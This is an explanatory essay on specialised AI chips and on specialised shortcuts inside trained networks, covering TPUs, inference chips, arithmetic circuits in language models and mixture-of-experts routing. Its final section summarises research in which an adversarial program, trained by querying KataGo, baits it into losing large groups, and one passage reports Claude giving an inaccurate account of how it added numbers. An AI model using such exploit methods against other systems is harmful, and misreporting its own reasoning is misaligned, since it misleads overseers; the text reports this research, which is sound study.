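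Myer and Sutherland (1968), in *On the Design of Display Processors*, called this cycle the "wheel of reincarnation". Their display processor grew until it resembled a full computer with some special graphics features, and they then felt it needed a second, simpler processor to help it. They concluded that each turn of the wheel brings designers back to the simple display they started with, plus one more general-purpose computer.

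The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes a different way back to general-purpose hardware, which it calls the *cycle of reincarnation*. Engineers move a task to special hardware for speed, and that hardware gradually gains more computing power. Someone then notices that maintaining two unequal processors is inefficient and moves the task back to the CPU. Arithmetic on fractions went through a similar cycle. Intel introduced a separate chip for it in 1980 and began building it into its main processors in 1989.

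In that case, Intel kept the specialised circuit but moved it to another chip. Phones have also kept their specialised circuits. By 2018, general processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone's main chip, and specialised circuits for graphics, motion sensing, neural networks and other work filled the rest. A shift from separate chips to a single one can therefore look like a return to general hardware even when the amount of specialised circuitry is increasing.

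The wheel explains how a simple device becomes complex. Each new command solves a real problem and costs little, so designers keep adding them. This fits the history of GPUs up to CUDA. But GPUs did not then merge completely into CPUs. Manufacturers put small GPUs on the same chip as the CPU in many laptops, while the most powerful ones stayed separate. The wheel also doesn't predict how long a turn will take, or explain why Bitcoin chips have not become programmable. Users of those chips need only one function, so a new command would take up space without earning anything.

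### Makimoto's wave

Tsugio Makimoto, who spent much of his career in Hitachi's semiconductor business, noticed in 1987 that the chip industry seemed to change direction every ten years. The table follows his account in *Implications of Makimoto's Wave* (2013).

| Years | Direction | Typical products |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1967 | Standard | Interchangeable transistors |
| 1967–1977 | Custom | Chips for calculators and watches |
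| 1977–1987 | Standard | Microprocessors |
| 1987–1997 | Custom | Chips designed for one application |
| 1997–2007 | Standard | Chips that users program after purchase |
| 2007–2017 | Custom | Phone and tablet chips such as Apple's |
| 2017–2027 (forecast) | Standard | Flexible chips combining several kinds of processor |

Makimoto compares the industry to a pendulum. Customers want high performance, low power and products that differ from their rivals', which favours custom chips. They also want a low initial cost, a quick launch and the freedom to change their minds, which favours standard chips. When the industry moves too far towards one kind, the needs it has neglected push it back towards the other.

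A standard chip here means one that a manufacturer sells to many customers, whatever it computes. It need not be general-purpose; a GPU, for example, is both standard and specialised. Makimoto's *The Hot Decade of Field Programmable Technologies* describes chips that users can rewire as "standardized in manufacturing but customized in application". The wave is therefore only indirect evidence about how specialised computing has become.

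Makimoto's record of prediction is fairly good but short. In 1987 he correctly forecast a decade of custom chips followed by a decade of programmable ones, though a random guess would get both directions right one time in four. Design & Reuse's *Makimoto's Wave Revisited for Multicore SoC Design* (2014) dates the swings differently, arguing that the wave got stuck in its standard phase from the mid-1990s until about 2010, around 15 years instead of ten.

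Makimoto's forecast for 2017 to 2027 has about a year left, and the results are mixed. He expected chips to become so complex that custom designs would be too expensive for many applications. NVIDIA sold very large numbers of standard, programmable GPUs, as he might have expected, but Google, Amazon and other large companies also designed their own AI chips. If either outcome can count as a success, the forecast rules out very little.

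The pendulum describes real pressures, but it doesn't explain why a swing should take ten years or how far is too far. Changes in the quantities in Thompson and Spanuth's model explain the individual swings better. Microprocessors spread one design cost over many products. In the late 1980s, better design software made custom chips cheaper to develop, which lowered F. By the 2000s, the cost of preparing a new chip for manufacture was rising while the number sold of each design was falling, so F/N grew and programmable chips became more attractive. These changes had different causes and need not alternate regularly. The model leaves out other influences, such as the oversupply of standard chips in 1986, which Makimoto thinks encouraged manufacturers to turn to custom ones.

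### Will the pendulum swing back?

Thompson and Spanuth argue that this time the move to specialised chips may reinforce itself. As users leave general processors, the remaining buyers provide less money to improve them, so progress slows further and more users leave. Users who have rewritten their software for a specialised chip are also reluctant to pay to rewrite it again. Those with small or changeable needs, such as climate scientists, would be left with general processors that hardly improve. Manufacturing costs strengthen this cycle. A factory for the next generation of chips cost about $7 billion in 2017, and the number of companies making the most advanced chips had fallen from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2016.

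The weak point in this argument is that general and specialised chips often come from the same factories. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC make chips that other companies design, so money from AI chips also helps pay for the technology used to make the next CPU. General processors could lose many customers and still benefit from better manufacturing, although their designers would have less to spend on design. Small users can also rent specialised chips from cloud companies, which combine the demand of thousands of customers who couldn't pay for a chip design alone.

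A return to general hardware would probably require a new technology that made general processors improve quickly again. Cheaper chip design would favour specialised hardware. In the model, the number of chips needed to break even is proportional to the fixed cost, so if designing a chip and its software cost a tenth as much, a specialised chip with a twofold advantage would break even after about 8,000 chips instead of 81,000.

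## How specialised are the chips that run AI, and what are they fitted to?

Most AI chips are specialised for matrix multiplication, an operation that nearly all neural networks use. A model that can discuss law, write software and describe photographs can therefore run on hardware that is poor at most other calculations. Some companies have fixed much more of the calculation in silicon, in one case including the weights of a single model. The table orders the main designs by how much of the calculation they fix in advance.

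| Type of chip | What the designers fix | Example | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU with matrix units | Parallel arithmetic, with some circuits only for matrices | NVIDIA's Rubin | AI that needs little parallel arithmetic |
| TPU | Matrix arithmetic as the chip's main job | Google's TPU 8t | Networks that rarely multiply matrices |
| Chip for running models | Memory and connections that suit quick answers | Groq 3 | Models that keep changing their weights in use |
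| Transformer-only chip | The sequence of steps in a transformer | Etched's Sohu, as planned in 2024 | A different leading architecture |
| One-model chip | The model's weights as well | Taalas's HC1 | A better model |

### From graphics chips to the first TPU

GPUs are the most flexible of these chips, because programmers can use them for almost any parallel calculation. Etched, a startup that wanted to sell a more specialised chip, calculated in 2024 that only about 3% of the transistors in NVIDIA's H100 GPU do matrix arithmetic. The H100 has 528 tensor cores with 512 multiply-and-add circuits each, and each circuit takes about 10,000 transistors, for a total of 2.7 billion out of the chip's 80 billion. Etched attributes most of the rest to programmability, but this exaggerates what a specialised chip could save, since any chip also needs memory and wiring to supply its arithmetic circuits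 with data.

Designers removed most of the flexibility from Google's first TPU. Google began the project in 2013, after projecting that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chip has no caches and none of the circuits that a CPU uses to guess which instruction will come next. Control circuits take up 2% of its area, arithmetic 30% and memory for data 37%.

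Its main part is a grid of 256 by 256 circuits. The weights stay in place while the data flow across the grid, and each circuit passes its running total to a neighbour, so the chip rarely has to store intermediate results. Each circuit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 700 million cycles a second, this gives

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

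The chip works with 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually accurate enough for running a trained network. Multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit fractions.

On average, the TPU ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU and GPU that Google was using in 2015. It did 25 to 83 times as much work per watt, or 14 to 34 times including the host server's power. But the gains varied widely between networks. One image network ran 71 times as fast as on the CPU, while one LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, ran only 1.2 times as fast.

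Memory explains much of the difference. A chip can't calculate faster than its data arrive, so its speed is at most

min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

One of the most common networks run on the TPU did 400 operations for each byte of weights it read. The memory supplied 34 billion bytes a second, which limited the network to 13.6 trillion operations a second. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion, about an eighth of what the arithmetic circuits could do. They estimated that with the GPU's faster memory, the TPU would have been 30 to 50 times as fast as the other chips.

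Part of the TPU's advantage came from suiting Google's response-time limits, as well as the arithmetic in its neural networks. One application had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the GPU reached 37% of its maximum throughput and the TPU reached 80%, because the TPU's simpler design made its timing more predictable.

None of the networks in these tests was a transformer, since researchers introduced that architecture later in 2017. Google has since used TPUs to train and run its Gemini models, which are transformers. The first TPU could not train networks, and Google had to redesign the chip several times, but it kept the specialisation in matrix arithmetic through this major change of architecture.

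### Separate chips for training and for running models

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill, so the chip can use each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. In the next phase, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each one. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, and the chip reads 8.6 trillion bytes a second. It can read all the weights only about 123 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 123 tokens a second from that chip, however fast its arithmetic is. Serving many users together lets the chip use each reading of the weights for all of them, but it can make each of them wait longer.

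Different chips therefore suit training, prefill and decode. In April 2026, Google announced separate TPUs for training and for running models (heise online, *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, 2026).

| | TPU 8t, for training | TPU 8i, for running models |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, in quadrillion operations per second | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
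| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Memory bandwidth, in trillion bytes per second | 6.5 | 8.6 |

The training chip has only about 25% more peak speed than the TPU 8i. The larger differences are in memory and in how the chips connect. According to ServeTheHome, a message between 8i chips needs at most 7 hops, compared with 16 in Google's earlier network, though the earlier network suits training better. NAND Research notes that the 8i also lacks the previous generation's SparseCores. These circuits look up long lists of numbers that represent items such as products, which is especially useful for recommendations. Google replaced them with circuits that combine results from many chips.

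Vahdat, who heads AI infrastructure at Google, says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips can still run various workloads, and that the 8i does 80% more work per dollar than its predecessor. That figure includes every improvement between the two generations, so it does not show how much Google gained by separating the designs. Late in 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both chips and two further variants as "coming soon".

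NVIDIA kept its GPUs for general use and added a second kind of chip for decode. It licensed the design from the startup Groq in December 2025, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). Each Groq 3 chip has only 500 megabytes of memory, but this memory is on the chip itself and, daily.dev reports, delivers 150 trillion bytes a second. The chip can read its entire memory 300,000 times a second, while a TPU 8i can read its main memory about 30 times. But a rack of 256 Groq chips holds only 128 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need eight racks.

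The two kinds of NVIDIA chip share the work on every token. GPUs handle prefill. They also handle attention, the step that draws on earlier tokens, because the record of a long conversation takes up a lot of memory. The Groq chips compute the layers between the attention steps. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* reports that the system produced 3,400 tokens a second in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with a 31-billion-parameter model and a context of 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA says this is four times as fast as the closest alternative.

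Cerebras fits more memory next to the arithmetic circuits, 44 gigabytes, by making a chip 57 times the size of an H100. Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, received 1,833 tokens a second from it using Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. Amazon is pairing Cerebras chips with its own, much as NVIDIA pairs Groq's with GPUs.

Chips of this kind can still run many different models. They would lose value if models learned continuously while in use, as Sutton hopes, because training also requires calculating and storing changes to the weights. The size of the loss would depend on the chip's design. Google already recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers to learn from.

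### One architecture, then one model

Etched specialised further with Sohu, a chip it announced in 2024 that could run only transformers. The company removed most of the control circuits that let a GPU run other programs and used the space for arithmetic. By the company's own figures, an eight-chip server would replace 160 H100s and produce over 500,000 tokens a second, in total for all users, with a 70-billion-parameter model. Sohu could not have run AlphaFold 2, older image generators or the models that choose Instagram advertisements. Etched acknowledged that if another architecture replaced transformers, "our chips will be useless".

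The design also depended on how people would use the models. Etched argued that arithmetic, not memory, limits the speed of a busy server. In its example, with prompts of 2,048 tokens, answers of 128 tokens and many users at once, each batch takes 304 trillion operations and about 212 gigabytes of data. That is some 1,400 operations per byte, far more than a GPU needs to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. But models that reason at length write much longer answers, which shifts the work towards decode and makes memory more important, so a chip can become a worse fit even when the model architecture stays the same.

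Etched later changed its plans and now makes chips for running models with a variety of architectures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026). Its first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, installed a rack in July 2026 and then led an investment in the company. In *Etched*, Hamid (2026), whose firm also invested, says only that the original idea expanded as the market evolved. The change is evidence that a transformer-only chip was a hard product to commit to, but not that it would have performed badly. eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* reports that Etched had released no independent test results by July, so the new chips are also hard to judge.

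The startup Taalas built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of its HC1 chip. The chip does not have to fetch those weights from separate memory, so it largely avoids the bottleneck that slows decode. Taalas measured more than 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 for Cerebras and 600 for Groq's earlier chip on the same model. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that the HC1 also uses a tenth of the power of Cerebras's chip and costs a twentieth as much to build.

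Owners can still adjust the HC1 a little through LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the built-in weights unchanged. But building the weights into the chip takes a lot of silicon. The HC1 uses 53 billion transistors for a model of 8 billion parameters, and at the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would fill about 125 of these chips. Taalas also had to store the weights at only 3 or 6 bits each, which can make a model's answers worse.

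Even a chip hard-wired with one model can have broad uses, because a person can ask the model in an HC1 about cooking, tax or poetry. But the owner can't install a different model. Sohu would have allowed a choice of transformer models but excluded some whole fields, such as protein folding with AlphaFold 2. So the claim that AI chips serve nearly all neural networks stops being true once a chip runs only transformers, while hard-wiring a single model is a disadvantage mainly when a better one comes out.

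### Did neural networks win because they suited the chips?

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning, which had to wait for GPUs even though researchers had long had most of the necessary algorithms. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

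This complicates Sutton's view that general methods win because they make good use of cheap computation. Better chips lower the cost of some calculations much more than others, so the method that benefits most depends partly on what the chips do well. Hooker cites capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks designed to better represent how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. A researcher with a limited budget would have had good reason to drop them, whatever their long-term potential.

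The first TPU sped up one network by a factor of 71 and another by only 1.2, for reasons unrelated to which network gave better answers. Similarly, poor use of the GPU could cancel most of the compute saved by the equivariant networks that Brehmer and colleagues studied.

However, luck was only part of the reason matrix arithmetic suited fast chips. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications in the usual method but only 2n² input numbers, so the chip can use each number n times. This reuse helps on any hardware where moving data takes more time or energy than arithmetic. Neural networks also shaped the hardware. Google designed the TPU because speech recognition networks already worked well enough that demand for them could overwhelm its data centres.

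*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that hardware and algorithms influence each other. It recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet common, partly because this creates a market for it. Mixture-of-experts models are a recent example of algorithms influencing hardware. They use only some of their parts for each token, which saves arithmetic but requires chips to exchange a lot of data. After these models had become popular, Google designed the network connecting its TPU 8i chips around that pattern of exchange.

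Hooker admits that her claim is difficult to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. The evidence supports a modest version: hardware affects when a method succeeds and which of several promising methods researchers develop. It doesn't show that chips can keep a much worse method dominant for long. More specialised chips could strengthen the effect. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware for transformers may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining many words at once. Etched counted on the same effect when it argued that any rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on its Sohu chip.

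### Chips take years, and models take months

Hooker says a new chip typically takes two to three years to develop and is only worth making if it will be used for more than three years. Designers therefore have to predict what AI will look like well after they start. Vahdat says Google began planning for greater demand for running models several years before the TPU 8i. Companies can also change their plans. StorageReview (2026) reports that NVIDIA appears to have replaced Rubin CPX, a planned chip for speeding up prefill, with the Groq system, which speeds up decode.

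The problem is worst for a chip that contains one model. If people want the model for L months after its release, and the chip arrives after d months, the chip has

L − d

months to earn back its cost. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and Taalas announced the HC1 in February 2026, 19 months later. Anyone who wanted the model for only 18 months would have had no use for the chip.

Taalas says it can now turn a new model into silicon in two months, which would leave 16 of those 18 months. It does this by changing only two of the chip's about 100 metal layers (falkai, *AI baked into silicon*). If this works for larger models, it would remove much of the timing problem, but owners would still have to replace the chips to change models. The chips would suit stable jobs, such as sorting messages, where an old model remains good enough. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas. It plans to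 combine the technology with its GPUs, so customers would not have to rely on hard-wired chips alone (AMD, 2026).

Model architectures change more slowly than individual models, but how slowly depends on how much detail counts as architecture. Etched argued in 2024 that leading language models had kept nearly the same architecture from GPT-2 in 2019 to Llama 3, and differed mainly in scale. This is broadly right, and five years is longer than Hooker's threshold of three. But Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, describe a shift from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, to mixtures of experts and to models that reason at length. A transformer-only chip could probably run both, but it might have been designed with too little memory or connections between chips that are too slow.

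Some newer models also replace part of the attention calculation, which is a more direct problem for a chip that fixes the steps of a transformer in hardware. SemiAnalysis describes how engineers wrote and tuned TPU kernels for mixtures of experts and for GDN layers, which serve a similar purpose to attention but need less computation for long texts. Because TPUs are programmable, Google could support these layers on existing chips by changing the software. Matrix multiplication has so far been stable enough to justify fixing it in silicon, but the case for fixing a whole transformer is much weaker.

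## Do general learning systems form specialised shortcuts inside themselves?

Chip designers fix a calculation in silicon when they expect to repeat it often enough to repay the cost. Training can similarly build specialised calculations into a network's weights, without anybody planning it. Researchers have found parts of trained networks that do one narrow job, including rules that work only in familiar cases. But they have also found parts that serve many tasks, so training does not always lead to narrower structure.

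### Why training might produce narrow parts

Training lowers a model's average error over its examples:

average error = Σ p(x) · error(x), summed over all cases x

Suppose that 99% of the additions in a model's training text involve numbers below 100, and that the model starts out equally bad at all additions. A rule that handles only numbers below 100 removes 99% of the error on addition, so a procedure for numbers of any length can remove only 1% more. The narrow rule may also be easier to learn through small changes to the weights, because each piece of it can help on its own, while half of a long procedure may give no right answers.

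Speed is another reason general learning systems form shortcuts. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can't spend longer on a harder problem in one pass. A language model can write out intermediate steps instead, but that takes many passes. Training may therefore favour amortisation, in which a network learns to produce directly an answer that would otherwise take many steps to compute. AlphaZero's network, for example, learned to recommend immediately the moves that its search preferred.

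The limited size of a network, however, discourages specialised shortcuts. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from Goodfire, a company that studies how networks work internally, argues that a model has a limited number of parameters for all its abilities, so training favours using the same machinery for several related tasks over building a separate part for each.

### Chess without search

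Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess program's search a network can replace. They had the chess program Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion scores, and the scoring would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best, without examining any of the opponent's replies.

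The table shows results from a tournament between the programs and from 10,000 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found the whole sequence of moves.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
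| AlphaZero | 400 steps | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | 400 steps | 2858 | 99.6% |

In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Larger networks and more data both improved the results.

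However, its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. People tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, ratings from the two groups of players may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Two of the network's weaknesses came from its training setup. Its input was the current position without the earlier moves, so it could not detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The training data also gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100%, so training did not favour a mate in three moves over a mate in five, and the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. For the version that played on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetition and let Stockfish choose among the top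 moves when the game was nearly won, so that version used a little search.

The tactical mistakes are a more basic limit. Four hundred steps of search added 440 rating points to Leela's network and 478 to AlphaZero's, so search can still find a good deal that a network's immediate judgement misses. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger transformer would close the gap to Stockfish.

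It is also unclear how much the transformer relies on recognising patterns and how much on calculation. With the number of parameters held constant, networks with eight or more layers solved about 80% of a smaller set of puzzles, while those with two or four layers solved 55% or less. Extra layers allow more steps of calculation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* found signs that Leela's network looks ahead to future moves internally, and this transformer might do the same.

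### How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test for shortcuts because an exact general procedure exists and children learn it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a procedure in four language models, chiefly Meta's Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching. While the model processes a problem such as "226 − 68 =", the researchers replace one part's activity with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changes a lot, that part matters in producing the answer.

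They found that about 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made every answer in that range more likely. Others responded to even numbers, to particular digit patterns, or to a remainder after division. An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule.

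Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. For 226 − 68, a rule that favours results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A second rule that favours results ending in 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a narrower range would leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because each rule makes some answers slightly more likely and the rules need no particular order.

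To test whether the model used the rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on problems where it did not. The model still got some answers right because other rules supported them. When the researchers instead chose neurons whose rules fitted a particular problem, switching off 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero in Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models.

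These experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter, but whether they count as separate rules depends partly on the categories the researchers chose. The models also read each number up to a limit (about 1,000 in Llama 3) as a single token. Column addition works on individual digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might learn a different method.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that are often easier to interpret than single neurons, and mapped how the features influence one another. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results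 gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature is a narrow rule about final digits, but the model uses it for sums, references and tables of astronomical measurements.

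Claude also used both a shortcut and a more general method when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One route went directly from Dallas to Austin, and the other went through Texas first. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the two-step route did affect the answer. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes, so the work shows that such mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

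### One adding machine for several tasks

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found more sharing between tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model converted August to 8, added 6 to get 14, and then converted 14 to February. Earlier work had found that language models represent the months as a circle, but the model did not get its answer by moving six places around it.

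The same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer, did much of the adding for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that part instead left accuracy at 86%.

The neurons fall into groups, each of which tracks the sum's remainder after division by a particular number, such as 2, 5 or 10. For 6 + 8, those remainders are 0, 4 and 4, which fit 14 but also 4 and 24. The model therefore needs groups for larger numbers, such as 20 and 100, to distinguish these answers. The groups for smaller numbers still help because those for larger numbers are imprecise. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model became more likely to choose numbers next to the correct answer.

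The researchers also copied the model's activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14. Across many such tests, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. This worked even for many month questions the model had got wrong, so it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to the right month. One weakness is that when the researchers adjusted the groups directly, they had to make the signals many times stronger than normal. Other parts of the model probably contribute to the answer too.

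Models also seem to use some of these neurons regardless of how a problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A compact set of neurons was important for all three forms. The researchers then took problems that a model had solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity probably already contained the right answer, which would explain some of that success, so the overlap between the three sets of neurons is better evidence that the model uses the same machinery for each form.

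Researchers disagree about whether to call this a procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add by rotating it, which sounds much more like an algorithm than a collection of rules. Nikankin and colleagues regard such findings as part of a more complex mechanism. The two descriptions can overlap, because a neuron that responds to sums with a given remainder looks like an isolated rule when studied alone but like part of a larger calculation when studied with its group. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that exact calculation and heuristics may coexist in one model. A practical test is to try numbers far outside the familiar range, which an exact procedure for addition should handle and a collection of rules probably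 would not.

### When training finds the general procedure

Small networks can learn an exact procedure, sometimes after first memorising the answers. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Researchers train a small transformer on some of the possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. At first it gets the training pairs right and does badly on the others. Long after its training score becomes nearly perfect, it starts to get the unseen pairs right as well. Researchers call this delayed generalisation, or grokking.

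Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one of these networks had learned. It turned the numbers into angles around a circle and added the angles using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

where x and y are the angles for the two numbers. The products on the right depend on the separate numbers, and combining them gives the angle of the sum. This works for every pair, including those the network never saw.

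The delay probably occurs because memorising is easier to learn but takes up more of the network. Each memorised pair needs extra information in the weights, while the circular method uses the same weights for all pairs. These experiments usually include a penalty on large weights, which gradually favours the circular method once both methods give the right answers. Goodfire describes a similar pressure towards reuse in a large language model, but there it comes from the number of tasks that must share limited space.

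Small models can also learn ordinary addition exactly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer to add multi-digit numbers and verified its whole method, including how it handles the rare cases that a partial rule would get wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues did not see this sudden change when they examined Pythia-6.9B at different stages of its training. The model's rules for arithmetic built up gradually. They already explained most of its correct answers at the earliest stage studied, which was the first at which the model was good at arithmetic. Training only on modular addition pushes a small network to perfect that task, whereas arithmetic is a tiny part of what a language model learns. It is not known whether much longer training, or more arithmetic in the training data, would replace the rules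 with an exact procedure.

Experiments across languages give clearer evidence that training can produce general parts in a large model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages, while separate features tracked which language was in use. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in the language of the question. The languages shared the most features in the middle layers, and they shared more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. English was still the default language for output.

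### Do the parts of mixture-of-experts models divide by subject?

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as medicine or law, so any division of labour has to emerge from training. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), some researchers think that experts specialise in broad subjects such as biology or programming, while others think they mostly respond to surface features such as grammar.

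Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked instead at the neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron's importance for a subject as

importance = √(Σ (p · a)²) · w

where a is how active the neuron is on a token, p is the weight that the router gives its expert, and w measures how strongly the neuron affects the expert's output. The sum is over all the tokens in a sample of text. They then compared the top 6.25% of neurons for different samples covering conversation, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

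Two samples on the same subject shared 58–74% of their top neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples on different subjects and about 6% expected by chance. The neurons therefore specialise considerably by subject, but the division into experts doesn't match the division into subjects. For a typical subject, 13–23% of the experts had more than their share of the neurons important only for that subject, and together they contained 66–83% of those neurons. The router also used these experts more for their own subject than for others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model, though most of them were still used for several subjects.

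This explains how both groups could find support for their views. "Subject" also seems too simple a label, because the form of the task mattered too. Within the same subject, the top neurons for multiple-choice questions and for written answers overlapped by only about 35%, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same form.

*The Expert Strikes Back* reaches a compatible conclusion using a different method. It describes experts as specialising in small operations that often occur within one field. For example, one expert in the OLMoE model handles legal and patent citations. Early layers tend to deal with the forms of words, and later ones with knowledge and formatting.

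The amount of specialisation also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how routers treat Hebrew and English, and found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model preferred one of the two languages, while only about a quarter did in a Nemotron model.

### How a shortcut fails in Go

A shortcut can go unnoticed for years if the system never faces a case where the shortcut fails. The clearest example is in KataGo, which learns Go by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but otherwise played by the normal rules. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

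In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the whole group, often until the move before.

The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, a level at which it is much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million steps per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Searching that much is hardly a practical defence, because it takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

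Yet the adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used similar tricks against several leading Go programs.

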